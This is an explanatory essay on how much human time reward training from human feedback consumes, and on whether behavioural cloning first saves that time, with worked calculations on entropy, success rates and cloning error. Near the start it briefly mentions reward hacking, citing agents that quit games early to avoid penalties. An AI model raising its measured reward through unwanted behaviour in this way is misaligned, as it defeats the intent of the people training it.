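# Human evaluation time as the bottleneck in training AI agents by reward, and learning from human behaviour first as a remedy

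## How agents are trained from human judgement, and where the human hours go

Human-in-the-loop reward training teaches an AI agent a task by having people judge what it does. Their judgements serve as the agent's reward, or a second program converts them into one, and a learning algorithm changes the agent so that it earns more reward. Researchers usually call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have applied it to simulated and physical robots, video games and language models, mostly for tasks that nobody knows how to score with a program. Unlike automatic scoring, it requires an ongoing supply of people's time.

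*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) gives the example of asking someone "to set a cup down near you". Anyone watching can tell whether the person has done it, but a scoring program would have to recognise the request however it was worded, accept any reasonable way of carrying it out, ignore the colour of the cup, and decide what counts as "near". The team wrote scoring programs for a few simpler tasks in its simulated playhouse, such as putting one named object next to another. Agents trained with those programs did well on the scripted tasks but struggled when real people gave them instructions.

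Success is also hard to measure on a real robot. *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. The robot can complete every motion and still leave the cup dirty, so cleanliness needs its own test. Engineers can instead reward something easier to measure, but this risks reward hacking, in which the agent raises its measured reward through behaviour that nobody wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), includes cases of agents that quit a game early because quitting avoided a penalty.

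### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent has a policy, the rule (usually a neural network) by which it chooses actions from what it observes. After each action, the surroundings change and the agent receives a new observation and a number, the reward. One run from start to finish, say from the request for the cup until time runs out, is an episode. The learning algorithm adds up the reward over many episodes and adjusts the policy so that actions which tended to precede high totals become more likely. The agent isn't shown the right action, so it has to find good behaviour by trying things out, which is called exploration. An agent with a randomly initialised policy at first acts more or less at random.

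In a video game, the reward can come from the score. For the cup, a person could in principle type in a reward after every attempt, but Kaufmann and colleagues consider this usually impractical. Someone would have to score the agent at least once per episode, learning would stall while the agent waited, and people find it hard to score consistently.

The dominant solution is a reward model, a network that learns to predict human judgements and then rewards the agent in the evaluators' place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues made this work with modern neural networks in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Their system records the agent as it acts and picks pairs of clips from the recordings, each one or two seconds long. A person says which clip in each pair is better, and this answer is called a comparison, or preference label. The reward model trains on the answers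 collected so far, and the policy trains on the reward that the model predicts. All of this runs at the same time, so the agent doesn't wait for the person. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Comparing clips works well for tasks where two attempts look alike. The Interactive Agents Team found that two free-form episodes, each with its own room, conversation and goal, were too different to rank. Its raters instead watched one recording at a time and marked the moments when the agent moved towards or away from the goal, making about 14 marks per five-minute episode.

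### Showing and judging

*Human-Interactive Robot Learning*, by Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, sorts human teaching into demonstration, correction, evaluation and ranking. Demonstration and correction convey what to do, while evaluation and ranking, which are forms of judgement, convey only how good something was.

A demonstration is a recording of a person doing the task, including the actions they took. The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the person's action in each recorded situation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this as ordinary supervised learning, the method used to train a network to label photographs. The network proposes an action for each situation, and the algorithm adjusts the network to bring its proposal closer to the recorded action. Behavioural cloning uses no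 reward or exploration, and nobody has to watch the agent's failed attempts.

One weakness of the method is that it assumes the demonstrator acted well. Another is covariate shift, in which small errors carry a cloned policy into situations that no demonstrator entered, where it has no examples to copy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) counts covariate shift among the main obstacles to trusting cloned policies.

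A policy cloned from human behaviour can serve as the starting point for reward training, in which case it is called a behavioural prior. This use of the term comes from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an earlier paper by the same DeepMind group, which wanted a model with human-like responses in many kinds of interaction before reward training began. The 2022 agents started as clones of human players, and reward training then improved them while the cloning continued.

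A demonstration is concrete and rich in information, but as Baraka and colleagues point out, it requires a teacher who can do the task, and giving many demonstrations is a nuisance. People can also recognise some behaviours that they can't produce. Christiano and colleagues give the example of robots with many joints and a very non-human shape. A comparison requires much less of the person but carries much less information.

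### Where the hours go

Human time means person-hours, so two people working for one hour count as two person-hours. The hours go to several activities, and published figures differ in which ones they include.

Giving demonstrations is the most obvious use of human hours. For the robot tasks in *Real2Sem2Real* (2026), an operator steering the arm by remote control needed about 48 seconds per demonstration, including scene resets, so 150 demonstrations took about two hours. Harder tasks can take far longer. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), an operator in virtual reality made 230 attempts over 35 minutes to get 10 acceptable demonstrations, or three and a half minutes of work for each usable recording of at most five seconds. This figure comes from one operator in one session, so it is weak evidence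 of the typical time needed, but it shows that the length of a dataset can greatly understate the human effort behind it.

People also have to think up and write the instructions. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, one player invented a task for a second player to carry out. Posing the task took 26 seconds on average, and doing it took 28. Episodes lasted 55 seconds on average and occupied both players, so the average demonstration took nearly two person-minutes.

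Human hours also go into watching and judging. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds per comparison. Judging text takes longer than judging a two-second clip, and the time varies much more. Annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models for language models, took from 10 seconds to five minutes per pair of answers. Fewer than 20 of them produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort took about nine months.

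Correcting mixes the two activities. In the robot experiments in *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), an operator places the objects, watches the policy work, and takes over when it goes wrong. As the policy improves, the operator takes over less often but still has to be there watching. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Relative to the length of an optimal solution, interventions demanded more of all eight people than demonstrations did. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections.

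On a real robot, somebody has to reset the scene between attempts, for example by putting a cup back on the table. This work is easy to overlook because simulated scenes can be reset automatically. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) tried to automate resets with an arm that ran two policies, each undoing the other's work. They recorded every human intervention and found that people still had to help. Under one of the two scheduling rules they compared, most of the extra human time was spent on cubes that had ended up out of reach. Resets can also take little human time. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learned hard tasks by reversing demonstrations of easy ones. An operator spent 21 to 45 seconds per task recovering from failed resets over the entire run, compared with 33 to 52 minutes per task to demonstrate the hard tasks directly.

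All of this fits into one piece of bookkeeping:

total human time = (demonstrations × time per demonstration) + (judgements × time per judgement)

The identity holds only if the unit times include all the human work involved. Time per demonstration includes failed attempts, resets and writing instructions. Time per judgement includes watching the behaviour and any work needed to stage it. For a correction, the time spent supervising counts towards judgements, and the takeover counts as a short demonstration. Counted this way, the 150 robot demonstrations above took two hours, and a thousand video comparisons at four seconds each took a little over one. The identity is true by definition and predicts nothing, but it helps to show when time saved on demonstrations is spent on judgements instead, or vice versa.

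### Why people are the scarce part

Reinforcement learning systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, as Christiano and colleagues note in explaining why direct human reward would take too much human time. An engineer can run a hundred copies of a simulation at once and collect a thousand hours of experience in ten hours, or less if the simulation runs faster than real time. A judge can't watch a hundred screens at once. In the video comparisons, a person saw two to four seconds of footage and answered in three to five seconds, which is roughly normal viewing speed. The Interactive Agents Team gave its raters an interface for browsing quickly through recordings, which surely helps, but by far less than a factor of a hundred. Watching a thousand hours at normal speed would take a thousand person-hours however the work was divided, which is 25 forty-hour weeks for one person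 or one week for 25 people.

In *Real2Sem2Real*, an operator spent two hours on 150 demonstrations. In the same time, a single graphics processor could generate 2,000 synthetic ones, after about 25 minutes of preparatory computing and one minute of filming by a person. A second processor would double the output without adding human time. Synthetic data is also cheaper for language models. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human preference example at about $1.30, against one to two cents for one that AI models wrote and labelled. Running physical robots falls between human work and pure computation, because they operate in real time and often need an attendant.

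With a reward model, an agent can practise for days on the predictions of a network trained on an afternoon of human comparisons. Someone still has to make those comparisons, and choosing between two clips of aimless flailing provides little information. The DeepMind group's 2020 case for delaying human evaluation until the agent behaves reasonably starts from this problem.

An agent that starts from scratch needs no demonstrations, so all the human time goes into judging its behaviour. Giving it a behavioural prior means people must also spend time on demonstrations. On time alone, the prior is worth having only if it saves more judging time than the demonstrations take.

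Small-scale results suggest that starting with demonstrations may or may not save human time. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), one demonstration plus 10 comparisons taught a system as much about the desired reward as 20 to 35 comparisons alone, depending on the task. The demonstration thus replaced 10 to 25 comparisons. At three to five seconds per comparison, that would save about half a minute to two minutes, but giving a robot demonstration can easily take that long. The demonstrations in that study informed the estimate of the reward, not the starting policy, so this ratio is only suggestive. Poor demonstrations could also slow learning.

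In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) estimated from published prices that a human-written example answer costs one to two times as much as a preference label. Spending under a tenth of the data budget on example answers first, and the rest on preferences, improved language models' results on school mathematics by 15 to 20% over preferences alone. But another AI model wrote the mathematics examples, so the experiment did not measure human hours. The language models had also already learned from an enormous body of text, and the budget leaves out the time people spent writing it.

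Recordings that people made for other reasons take no new human time, and one set of demonstrations can serve many tasks. Demonstrations made for a single task reduce total human time only if they save more evaluation time on that task than they took to make. For each kind of agent, the question is whether a behavioural prior lowers the total human time or only moves the effort from judging to demonstrating.

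## The 2020 argument that agents should behave reasonably before people judge them

Near the start of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, before describing any agents or experiments, the DeepMind group gives a theoretical argument for delaying human judgement. For simplicity, the group first assumes that every attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and that the evaluator can always tell which. Even then, it argues, almost all the time spent judging an untrained agent is wasted.

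In a simplified version of the cup task, the agent makes three choices in a row: where to reach, how to grip and where to put the cup down. Each choice has ten options, only one of which is right, and a wrong choice ruins the attempt. An agent that chooses at random succeeds in one attempt out of 1,000, the same success rate as in the group's own example. Real tasks involve many more choices, though most of them leave more room for error.

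### The information in a verdict

A verdict here means one judgement of success or failure for a whole attempt, and it helps an agent learn when it varies with what the agent does. An untrained agent fails nearly every time, whatever it does, while an already competent one succeeds and fails often enough for a learning algorithm to work out what separates the two.

Information theory can express this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Let B be the agent's behaviour in an episode and Y the verdict. The mutual information I[B;Y] measures how much knowing one of them reduces uncertainty about the other:

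I[B;Y] = H[Y] − H[Y|B] ≤ H[Y]

H[Y] is the entropy of the verdict, meaning the uncertainty about it before anyone has seen the behaviour. H[Y|B] is the uncertainty that remains once the behaviour is known. For an agent with success rate p, the entropy is

H[Y] = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This comes to about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and exactly 1 bit at p = 0.5. So 88 verdicts on the untrained agent carry at most as much information as one verdict on an agent that succeeds half the time.

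These figures are upper limits, which an imperfect judge does not reach. If a judge mistakes 1% of successes for failures and 1% of failures for successes, each verdict on an agent with p = 0.5 loses 8% of its information. At p = 0.001 the loss is 44%, and about ten out of every eleven successes that the judge reports are really failures. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses this kind of noise in the training of language models. In its analysis, errors that are equally likely in both directions lower a model's maximum learning speed, and learning stops once the verdicts are no better than coin flips. The group assumed a faultless evaluator for the sake of argument, so its account makes the untrained agent's position look better than it is.

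The number of bits is also a poor guide to their value. In the toy task, one demonstration identifies the right sequence among 1,000 possibilities, which provides about 10 bits, nearly 900 times as much as a verdict on the untrained agent. But a recording of a real person fetching a cup also contains the person's route, pace and pauses, and a clone trained to predict every action has to learn those too. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that pass-or-fail rewards give language models very few bits but that all of them concern the task, whereas most of the bits in ordinary text don't. This would explain why reward training can produce strong gains in as few as ten steps. The essay also accepts that a model must first succeed at a nontrivial rate. The entropy bound is therefore a good reason not to judge an agent that almost always fails,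 but we can't use it to calculate how many verdicts a demonstration is worth.

### Waiting for the first success

The group next counts how many attempts an evaluator would have to watch before seeing a success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, or about 1,000 when p = 0.001. Even after watching 1,000 attempts at that rate, an evaluator has a 37% chance of having seen no success. Longer tasks require far more attempts. If the toy task had six choices instead of three, the random agent would succeed once in a million attempts.

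Whether the failures in the meantime are useless depends on the learning algorithm. A common method for language models samples a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and makes the above-average attempts more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group of eight failures, where every reward equals the average of zero, so the model doesn't change. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This chance is 0.8% at p = 0.001, 57% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.5. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula as one of four measures of how much a group can teach.

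Other algorithms do learn from failures alone. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes scoring each success +1 and each failure −1, without subtracting the average. It includes a proof that the updates from all-failed groups then tend to raise the chance that at least one attempt in a group succeeds. However, these updates are usually small when success is very rare, because small changes in the policy then have little effect on the success rate. In the toy task, each failure rules out only one of 1,000 sequences, so even an agent that never repeated a failed sequence would need about 500 attempts on average.

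Partial credit makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the evaluator reports how many choices the agent got right before its first mistake, and the agent immediately learns any choice that earns credit. It then needs about ten attempts to find each right choice, or 30 in all. Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, used partial credit to train a medical model. Their example scoring sheet for a question about chest pain gives two points for advising immediate emergency evaluation, two for mentioning emergency services and one for listing warning signs, so an answer that does only one of these still scores higher than an answer that does none. An AI model did the scoring, so the experiment provides no evidence about human time, and a person would need longer to check several criteria than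 to give one verdict. But each evaluation would have to take about 33 times as long to cancel the drop from 1,000 attempts to 30. The DeepMind group's later raters, who marked moments of progress within an episode, also gave partial credit.

When every attempt short of success looks equally bad, the 1/p count is close to unavoidable. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proves a worst-case result about a language model that has to find one hidden good response. An algorithm that uses little feedback must either search through an exponential number of possibilities or keep sampling until the good response turns up, which takes longer the less likely the starting model is to produce it. But the theorem is about the number of responses the model generates. Generating them takes computer time, and it takes human time only if a person has to look at each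 one.

### Comparisons and the plateau

The group acknowledges that an evaluator can sometimes prefer one failure to another, and cites the comparison method of Christiano and colleagues. In the toy task, only 0.1% of random attempts succeed, but in 18% of pairs, one attempt gets the first choice right and the other gets it wrong. An evaluator who can see this difference can give feedback from the first hour.

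The group replies that comparisons are still likely to run into a plateau, a long stretch of early training in which performance barely improves. This is a well-known problem in learning by trial and error. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives the example of a chain of 50 positions with a goal at one end. Two of the three available actions move the agent away from the goal and one moves it closer. An agent that acts at random takes about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal, which is more than 30 million years at one step per second. Until it gets there, any sensible estimate of the change that would improve the policy is zero.

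This example doesn't count against comparisons, because an evaluator who can see the chain would prefer whichever attempt ended closer to the goal. Kakade and Langford's other example, which has only two states, is more relevant. The agent initially spends 80% of its time in one state and 20% in the other, where it can get more reward. As it learns to do well in the first state, it visits the second less and less, until its share of time there falls to as little as one in ten million, while its reward stays flat. Comparisons could cause the same problem. If evaluators prefer an agent that stands still to one that knocks the cup over, the agent will learn to stand still and will make fewer of the clumsy grasps from which it might have learned to pick up the cup.

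The group did not measure how often these plateaus occur or how long they last. By 2020, Christiano and colleagues had trained simulated robots and Atari agents from scratch on comparisons, so plateaus don't always prevent learning. The group's worry is more convincing for long tasks with many stages, where evaluators may not be able to see differences between early attempts that would matter later.

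### The performance difference lemma

The group also offers a mathematical reason to expect poor performance from agents that start from scratch, whatever the evaluators happen to like. The performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in their 2002 paper, is an exact formula for the gap between two policies. In the group's notation,

V^π\* − V^π = Σₛ π\*(s) Σₐ (π\*(a|s) − π(a|s)) Q^π(s,a)

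Here π is the agent's policy and π\* is the policy of an expert, such as a skilled person. V^π and V^π\* are the average rewards that the two policies earn. The letter s stands for a situation, or state, and π\*(s) is how often the expert is in it. The letter a stands for an action, while π\*(a|s) and π(a|s) are the probabilities that the expert and the agent choose it in situation s. Finally, Q^π(s,a) is the reward to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and then carries on with its own policy. (Kakade and Langford's version also has a constant that depends on how one measures time. Counting the expert's visits per episode, as below, makes it unnecessary.)

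In the toy task, the formula divides the gap between the expert and the random agent among the three choices. A success earns a reward of 1. The expert always succeeds and the agent succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, so the gap is 0.999. At the third choice, the right option is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing. The expert always picks the right option and the agent picks it a tenth of the time, which adds 0.9 to the gap. At the second choice, the right option is worth only 0.1 to the agent, because it then has a 10% chance of getting the third choice right. The second choice therefore adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. By the same reasoning, the first choice adds 0.009, which brings the total to 0.999. About 90% of the agent's shortfall comes from the third choice, which the agent reaches in only one attempt out of 100.

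Since the formula weights each situation by how often the expert is in it, the agent can close the gap only by choosing well in the expert's situations. An agent that never reaches them gets no feedback on what it does there. It has to visit them often to learn, but it can do that only if it already performs well. The group sees this circle as the intuitive cause of plateaus. A neural network can escape it to some extent by generalising. For example, an agent that has learned to grip a ball might manage a cup the first time it reaches one. Visiting the expert's situations is therefore strictly necessary only if they have nothing useful in common with the ones the agent knows.

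The group uses the same formula to find a solution. If the agent chose each action with the same probability as the expert in every situation, every term would be zero and the gap would vanish. Learning from recordings of people aims for this match. Exact copying isn't necessary, though, because the gap also vanishes if the agent takes different actions that work just as well, such as carrying the cup with the other hand.

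The formula doesn't include human time, so on its own it can't show that human time is the bottleneck. Under a reward model, a plateau takes up human time only if the model needs new human judgements to guide the agent through it. Where evaluators see a small fraction of the agent's experience, as in the system of Christiano and colleagues, human effort depends much less on how slowly the agent learns than the group's argument implies.

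Demonstrations can also help without cloning. Kakade and Langford suggested starting the agent in situations that a good policy tends to visit. In the toy task, someone could start the agent at the third choice, where a random guess succeeds one time in ten, and move the starting point back once the agent had learned that choice. The whole task would then take about 30 attempts, and a single demonstration would supply all the starting points. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the same idea, comparing the expert's situations to waypoints along the shortest path through a maze. Putting the agent in these situations can be difficult. A simulator can load any situation it has stored, but with a physical robot a person may have to arrange the scene by hand before each attempt.

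Zhu and colleagues tried something similar with language models, using the models' own successes in place of human demonstrations. When a model failed most of its attempts at a problem, they replayed the opening part of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there. In an experiment with a small model on mathematics problems, this reduced the training needed to reach a given level from 211 steps to 186. The gain is modest, perhaps because the method, unlike human demonstrations, requires the model to have solved a problem at least once.

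### Demonstrations first: a break-even calculation

The group therefore concludes that developers should build a behavioural prior before bringing in evaluators. By then, the agent should respond satisfactorily in a larger share of attempts, and ideally come close to an intelligent, cooperative person. Developers can then use human judgement to adapt and improve it. The group then built such a prior from recordings of people in its simulated playhouse.

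The argument doesn't include a calculation of when the demonstrations pay for themselves, but one is easy to add. Suppose that reward training needs K successes, that judging an attempt takes time t, and that the prior raises the success rate from p₀ to p₁. On time alone, the demonstrations are worth making if

time spent on demonstrations < K × t × (1/p₀ − 1/p₁)

The table shows how long an evaluator would have to watch to see 1,000 successes or 1,000 failures, assuming one-minute episodes judged at normal viewing speed.

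| Success rate | Most information per verdict | Hours to see 1,000 successes | Hours to see 1,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 bits | 16,667 | 17 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 bits | 1,667 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 167 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 1 bit | 33 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 bits | 19 | 167 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 bits | 17 | 16,667 |

A prior that raises the success rate from 0.001 to 0.5 saves about 16,600 hours of judging, or roughly eight years of full-time work. At two person-minutes per demonstration, about what the playhouse recordings took, people could make half a million demonstrations in that time. If the agent already succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, the same prior saves only 133 hours, enough for 4,000 demonstrations. The saving depends far more on the untrained agent's success rate than on the rate it reaches with the prior.

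The estimate in the first row of the table is probably too high, since it assumes that the agent keeps failing at the same rate while it collects 1,000 successes, and a learning agent should improve along the way. If its success rate doubled after every 100 successes, starting from 0.001, the total would be about 3,300 hours, half of them spent on the first 100 successes. Counting information instead of successes also reduces the estimate. Collecting 1,000 bits takes at least 1,460 hours at p = 0.001 and 17 hours at p = 0.5. Demonstrations still appear to save a lot of time under either assumption, but the saving is five to twelve times smaller than first calculated. Partial credit or useful comparisons could reduce it much further.

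In some cases the prior may need very little data. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected update for a given input shrinks towards zero as the model's rewards for that input become more alike. They then tested whether a little supervised training on example answers could get reward training going. For some datasets, examples for 1% of the inputs were enough for reward training to reach 96% of the reward it achieved with examples for all of them. This supports the idea that a prior can be useful well before it performs well, but the result may not carry over to an agent that starts from nothing, because these models had already learned from large amounts of text.

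### How cloning errors add up

The break-even example assumes that demonstrations get the agent to a success rate of 0.5. Whether they do depends on how a clone's small errors accumulate. The playhouse agents take 15 actions per second, or 900 in a one-minute episode. If every wrong action ruined the attempt and errors were independent, a clone that chose correctly 99.9% of the time would succeed in 41% of episodes, close to the ideal rate for judging. At 99% accuracy, it would succeed about once in 8,500 episodes, less often than the random agent in the toy task.

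Most single errors are harmless, of course. The more serious worry is covariate shift, because one error can lead to many more. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting shortfall can grow with the square of the episode's length. Suppose the clone errs with probability ε in situations that the expert visits, and an episode has T steps. At each step there is a chance of about ε that it leaves the familiar path, after which it may do badly on all of the remaining steps, of which there are at most T. Adding this up over T steps gives at most

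extra cost ≤ T²ε

where each step can cost at most 1. For the clone that is right 99.9% of the time, the bound allows 810 bad steps out of 900. If the clone stayed on the familiar path, it would expect fewer than one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the squared term to the learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems are this bad, so nobody can improve the bound in general. They also explain that the growth is only linear when the expert could recover from an error within a few steps and the learner has trained on the situations that its own errors lead to, because each error then does limited harm. In their method, the learner acts while the expert supplies the right action for the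 situations the learner gets into. This addresses the cause of the compounding but takes more of the expert's time.

A later analysis is kinder to plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, a standard training objective that penalises a policy according to how improbable it considered the expert's action. They assume for their main result that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and that the learner is able to represent the expert's policy. If the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

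shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner chooses between. The length of the episode doesn't appear. Roughly, this is because a policy that would depart from the expert in a tenth of episodes will almost certainly disagree with at least one of a few dozen recordings, however long each recording is. Longer episodes bring more chances to go wrong, but they also bring more evidence about which policies go wrong. The formula does require |Π| not to grow with the episode, which is reasonable when one network makes the decisions at every step. If reward accumulates at each step, so that R grows with the length, the shortfall grows linearly instead of quadratically.

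R stays fixed when people give one verdict per episode, so this analysis fits human judgement well. But unlike its ideal expert, people do the same thing differently on different occasions. For experts who vary, Foster and colleagues' guarantee is still independent of length when the total reward is bounded, but it improves more slowly: halving the shortfall takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. As the theory predicts, longer episodes didn't make clones worse in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, though the experts there were trained agents, not people. The learner may also be unable to represent what a person does, for instance because the person relies on something the recording leaves out. Long episodes are therefore no reason to dismiss cloning, but the theory can't supply the number of demonstrations to use in a particular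 break-even calculation.

### When failures become rare

The entropy formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a verdict on an agent that succeeds in 999 of 1,000 attempts carries at most 0.011 bits, the same as for an agent that fails in 999. When the agent nearly always succeeds, the evaluator is waiting for failures, and seeing 1,000 of them takes 16,667 hours. The group's argument covers only agents that rarely succeed. A behavioural prior moves the agent into the range where verdicts are informative, but successful reward training then moves it out again by making failures rare.

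Analyses of learning algorithms show the same symmetry. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the variance of a pass-or-fail reward is zero exactly when the model always fails or always succeeds. Razin and colleagues' theorem holds whether the average reward is poor or nearly optimal, and all four of Zhu and colleagues' measures peak at a success rate of one half. When failures are rare, labelling enough of them also takes more human time. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) estimated that this would take 110 days instead of four hours for an already careful agent in the Atari game Pong.

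Easy tasks can waste more training than hard ones. Zhu and colleagues gave a model head starts on problems it mostly failed, and on problems it mostly solved, they handicapped it by making it continue from the opening of a failed attempt. In one mathematics experiment, head starts alone reduced training from 211 steps to 186, and adding handicaps reduced it to 110. The model was already capable and its rewards were automatic, so the proportions could be quite different for a new robot judged by people.

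At p = 0.001, almost all of the possible improvement is still to come, whereas only a tenth of a percentage point remains at p = 0.999, and for many tasks it then makes sense to stop judging. If the remaining failures are dangerous, evaluators have to find them by some means other than watching ordinary attempts, such as setting harder tasks. Comparisons are also still somewhat useful at p = 0.999, because a person can prefer the neater of two successes.

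An average success rate can hide the fact that an agent always succeeds at some requests and always fails at others. Suppose an agent always succeeds when asked to lift a toy and always fails when asked to open a drawer. If the two requests are equally common, its overall success rate is 0.5, the best possible value in the table. Yet anyone who knows the request can predict the verdict, so the verdicts give no information about how the agent should change its behaviour. The calculation therefore has to be done separately for each kind of request, and a prior saves judging time only on requests that it turns from near-certain failures into things the agent sometimes gets right.

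## Simulated robots and Atari games trained from scratch on short comparisons

Christiano and colleagues' agents started from random behaviour, without demonstrations, and learned most of a set of simulated robot tasks and Atari games from between 30 minutes and five hours of human judging per task. This result came three years before the DeepMind group's argument, which implies that people who judge an untrained agent waste most of their time. It is the strongest evidence that they don't always do so.

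### Rewarding the agent live

In much earlier work, a person watched the agent and rewarded it as it acted. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced one such system, TAMER, in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. The trainer presses one key to approve of what the agent has just done and another to disapprove. A model learns to predict this feedback for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't look further ahead, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the long-term consequences.

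Training an agent by human evaluation can take very little of a person's time. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris in sessions of about 15 minutes, after 10 minutes of practice. By their third game the agents cleared 66 lines on average, while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that Knox and Stone tried cleared about 30 after hundreds of games. Other programs eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but needed thousands of games. Tetris suits live training because the agent makes less than one move per second. In a second task, a simulated car acted every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the system spread the feedback from each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

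Live feedback is also harder to interpret than it looks. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog and rate each step from −50 to 50. Everyone rated the same mediocre step, but some had previously seen the dog behave badly and others had seen it behave acceptably. The first group gave the step 9.8 on average and the second gave it −18.3. People were rating improvement, so a trainer can praise an action early in training and criticise the same action later.

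Their algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage of an action:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

Q^π(s,a) is again the reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V^π(s) is the reward to expect from that situation if the agent behaves as usual. Once the agent reliably takes the best action, that action is its usual behaviour and the advantage falls to zero, so the trainer can stop praising it without the agent unlearning it. One of the researchers used COACH to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. Hand-built image features that picked out the colours of the ball and of a cylinder made the problem much easier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft, still with a live trainer.

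A TAMER agent learns only while someone is watching, because it gets no new feedback when it practises alone. An Atari run in the 2017 experiments lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play at the game's normal speed. A live trainer working forty hours a week would need about 23 weeks to watch it. Christiano and colleagues thought live training would take too much human time for even the simplest of their tasks.

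Some Atari games need less experience. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people train agents to play Bowling, where the player makes only a few decisions per ball. Each person gave about 1,000 feedback signals in 15 minutes, and six of the nine trained an agent that bowled better than they did. The agents also outscored an earlier system trained on human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues suggest that feedback works better than demonstrations when a task is hard to perform but easy to criticise.

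### Turning comparisons into a reward

Christiano and colleagues also trained a model to predict human judgement, but they used its predictions as a reward for the agent to maximise over many steps, rather than to choose each action directly. The agent can then practise alone while people compare clips of its behaviour and the reward model trains on their answers.

The reward model gives every step of a clip a number. Adding these up gives a total for each clip, R₁ and R₂, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the totals into a prediction of which clip a person will prefer:

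P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals. If clip 1 scores 2 and clip 2 scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1), or 73%. A lead of two points would make it 88%, and a tie 50%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

Training adjusts the numbers to make the answers people gave more probable. The penalty for each answer is −log P, where P is the probability the model assigned to it. In the example, if the person picks clip 1, the penalty is 0.31 and the totals move slightly apart, while picking clip 2 gives a penalty of 1.31 and a push in the other direction that is 2.7 times as strong. People sometimes press the wrong key, so the researchers assumed that one answer in ten is random. This caps the predicted probability at 95% and limits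 how much a single careless answer can distort the rewards.

Judges could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell, and the system discarded the pairs they couldn't judge. To choose pairs, the system trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and showed people the ones on which the models disagreed most. This was a crude way to look for informative comparisons, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

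### Results on robots and games

The eight simulated robot tasks included making a one-legged robot hop and a four-legged one walk. Agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward, which the researchers knew but hid from the agents learning from comparisons. At three to five seconds each, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes.

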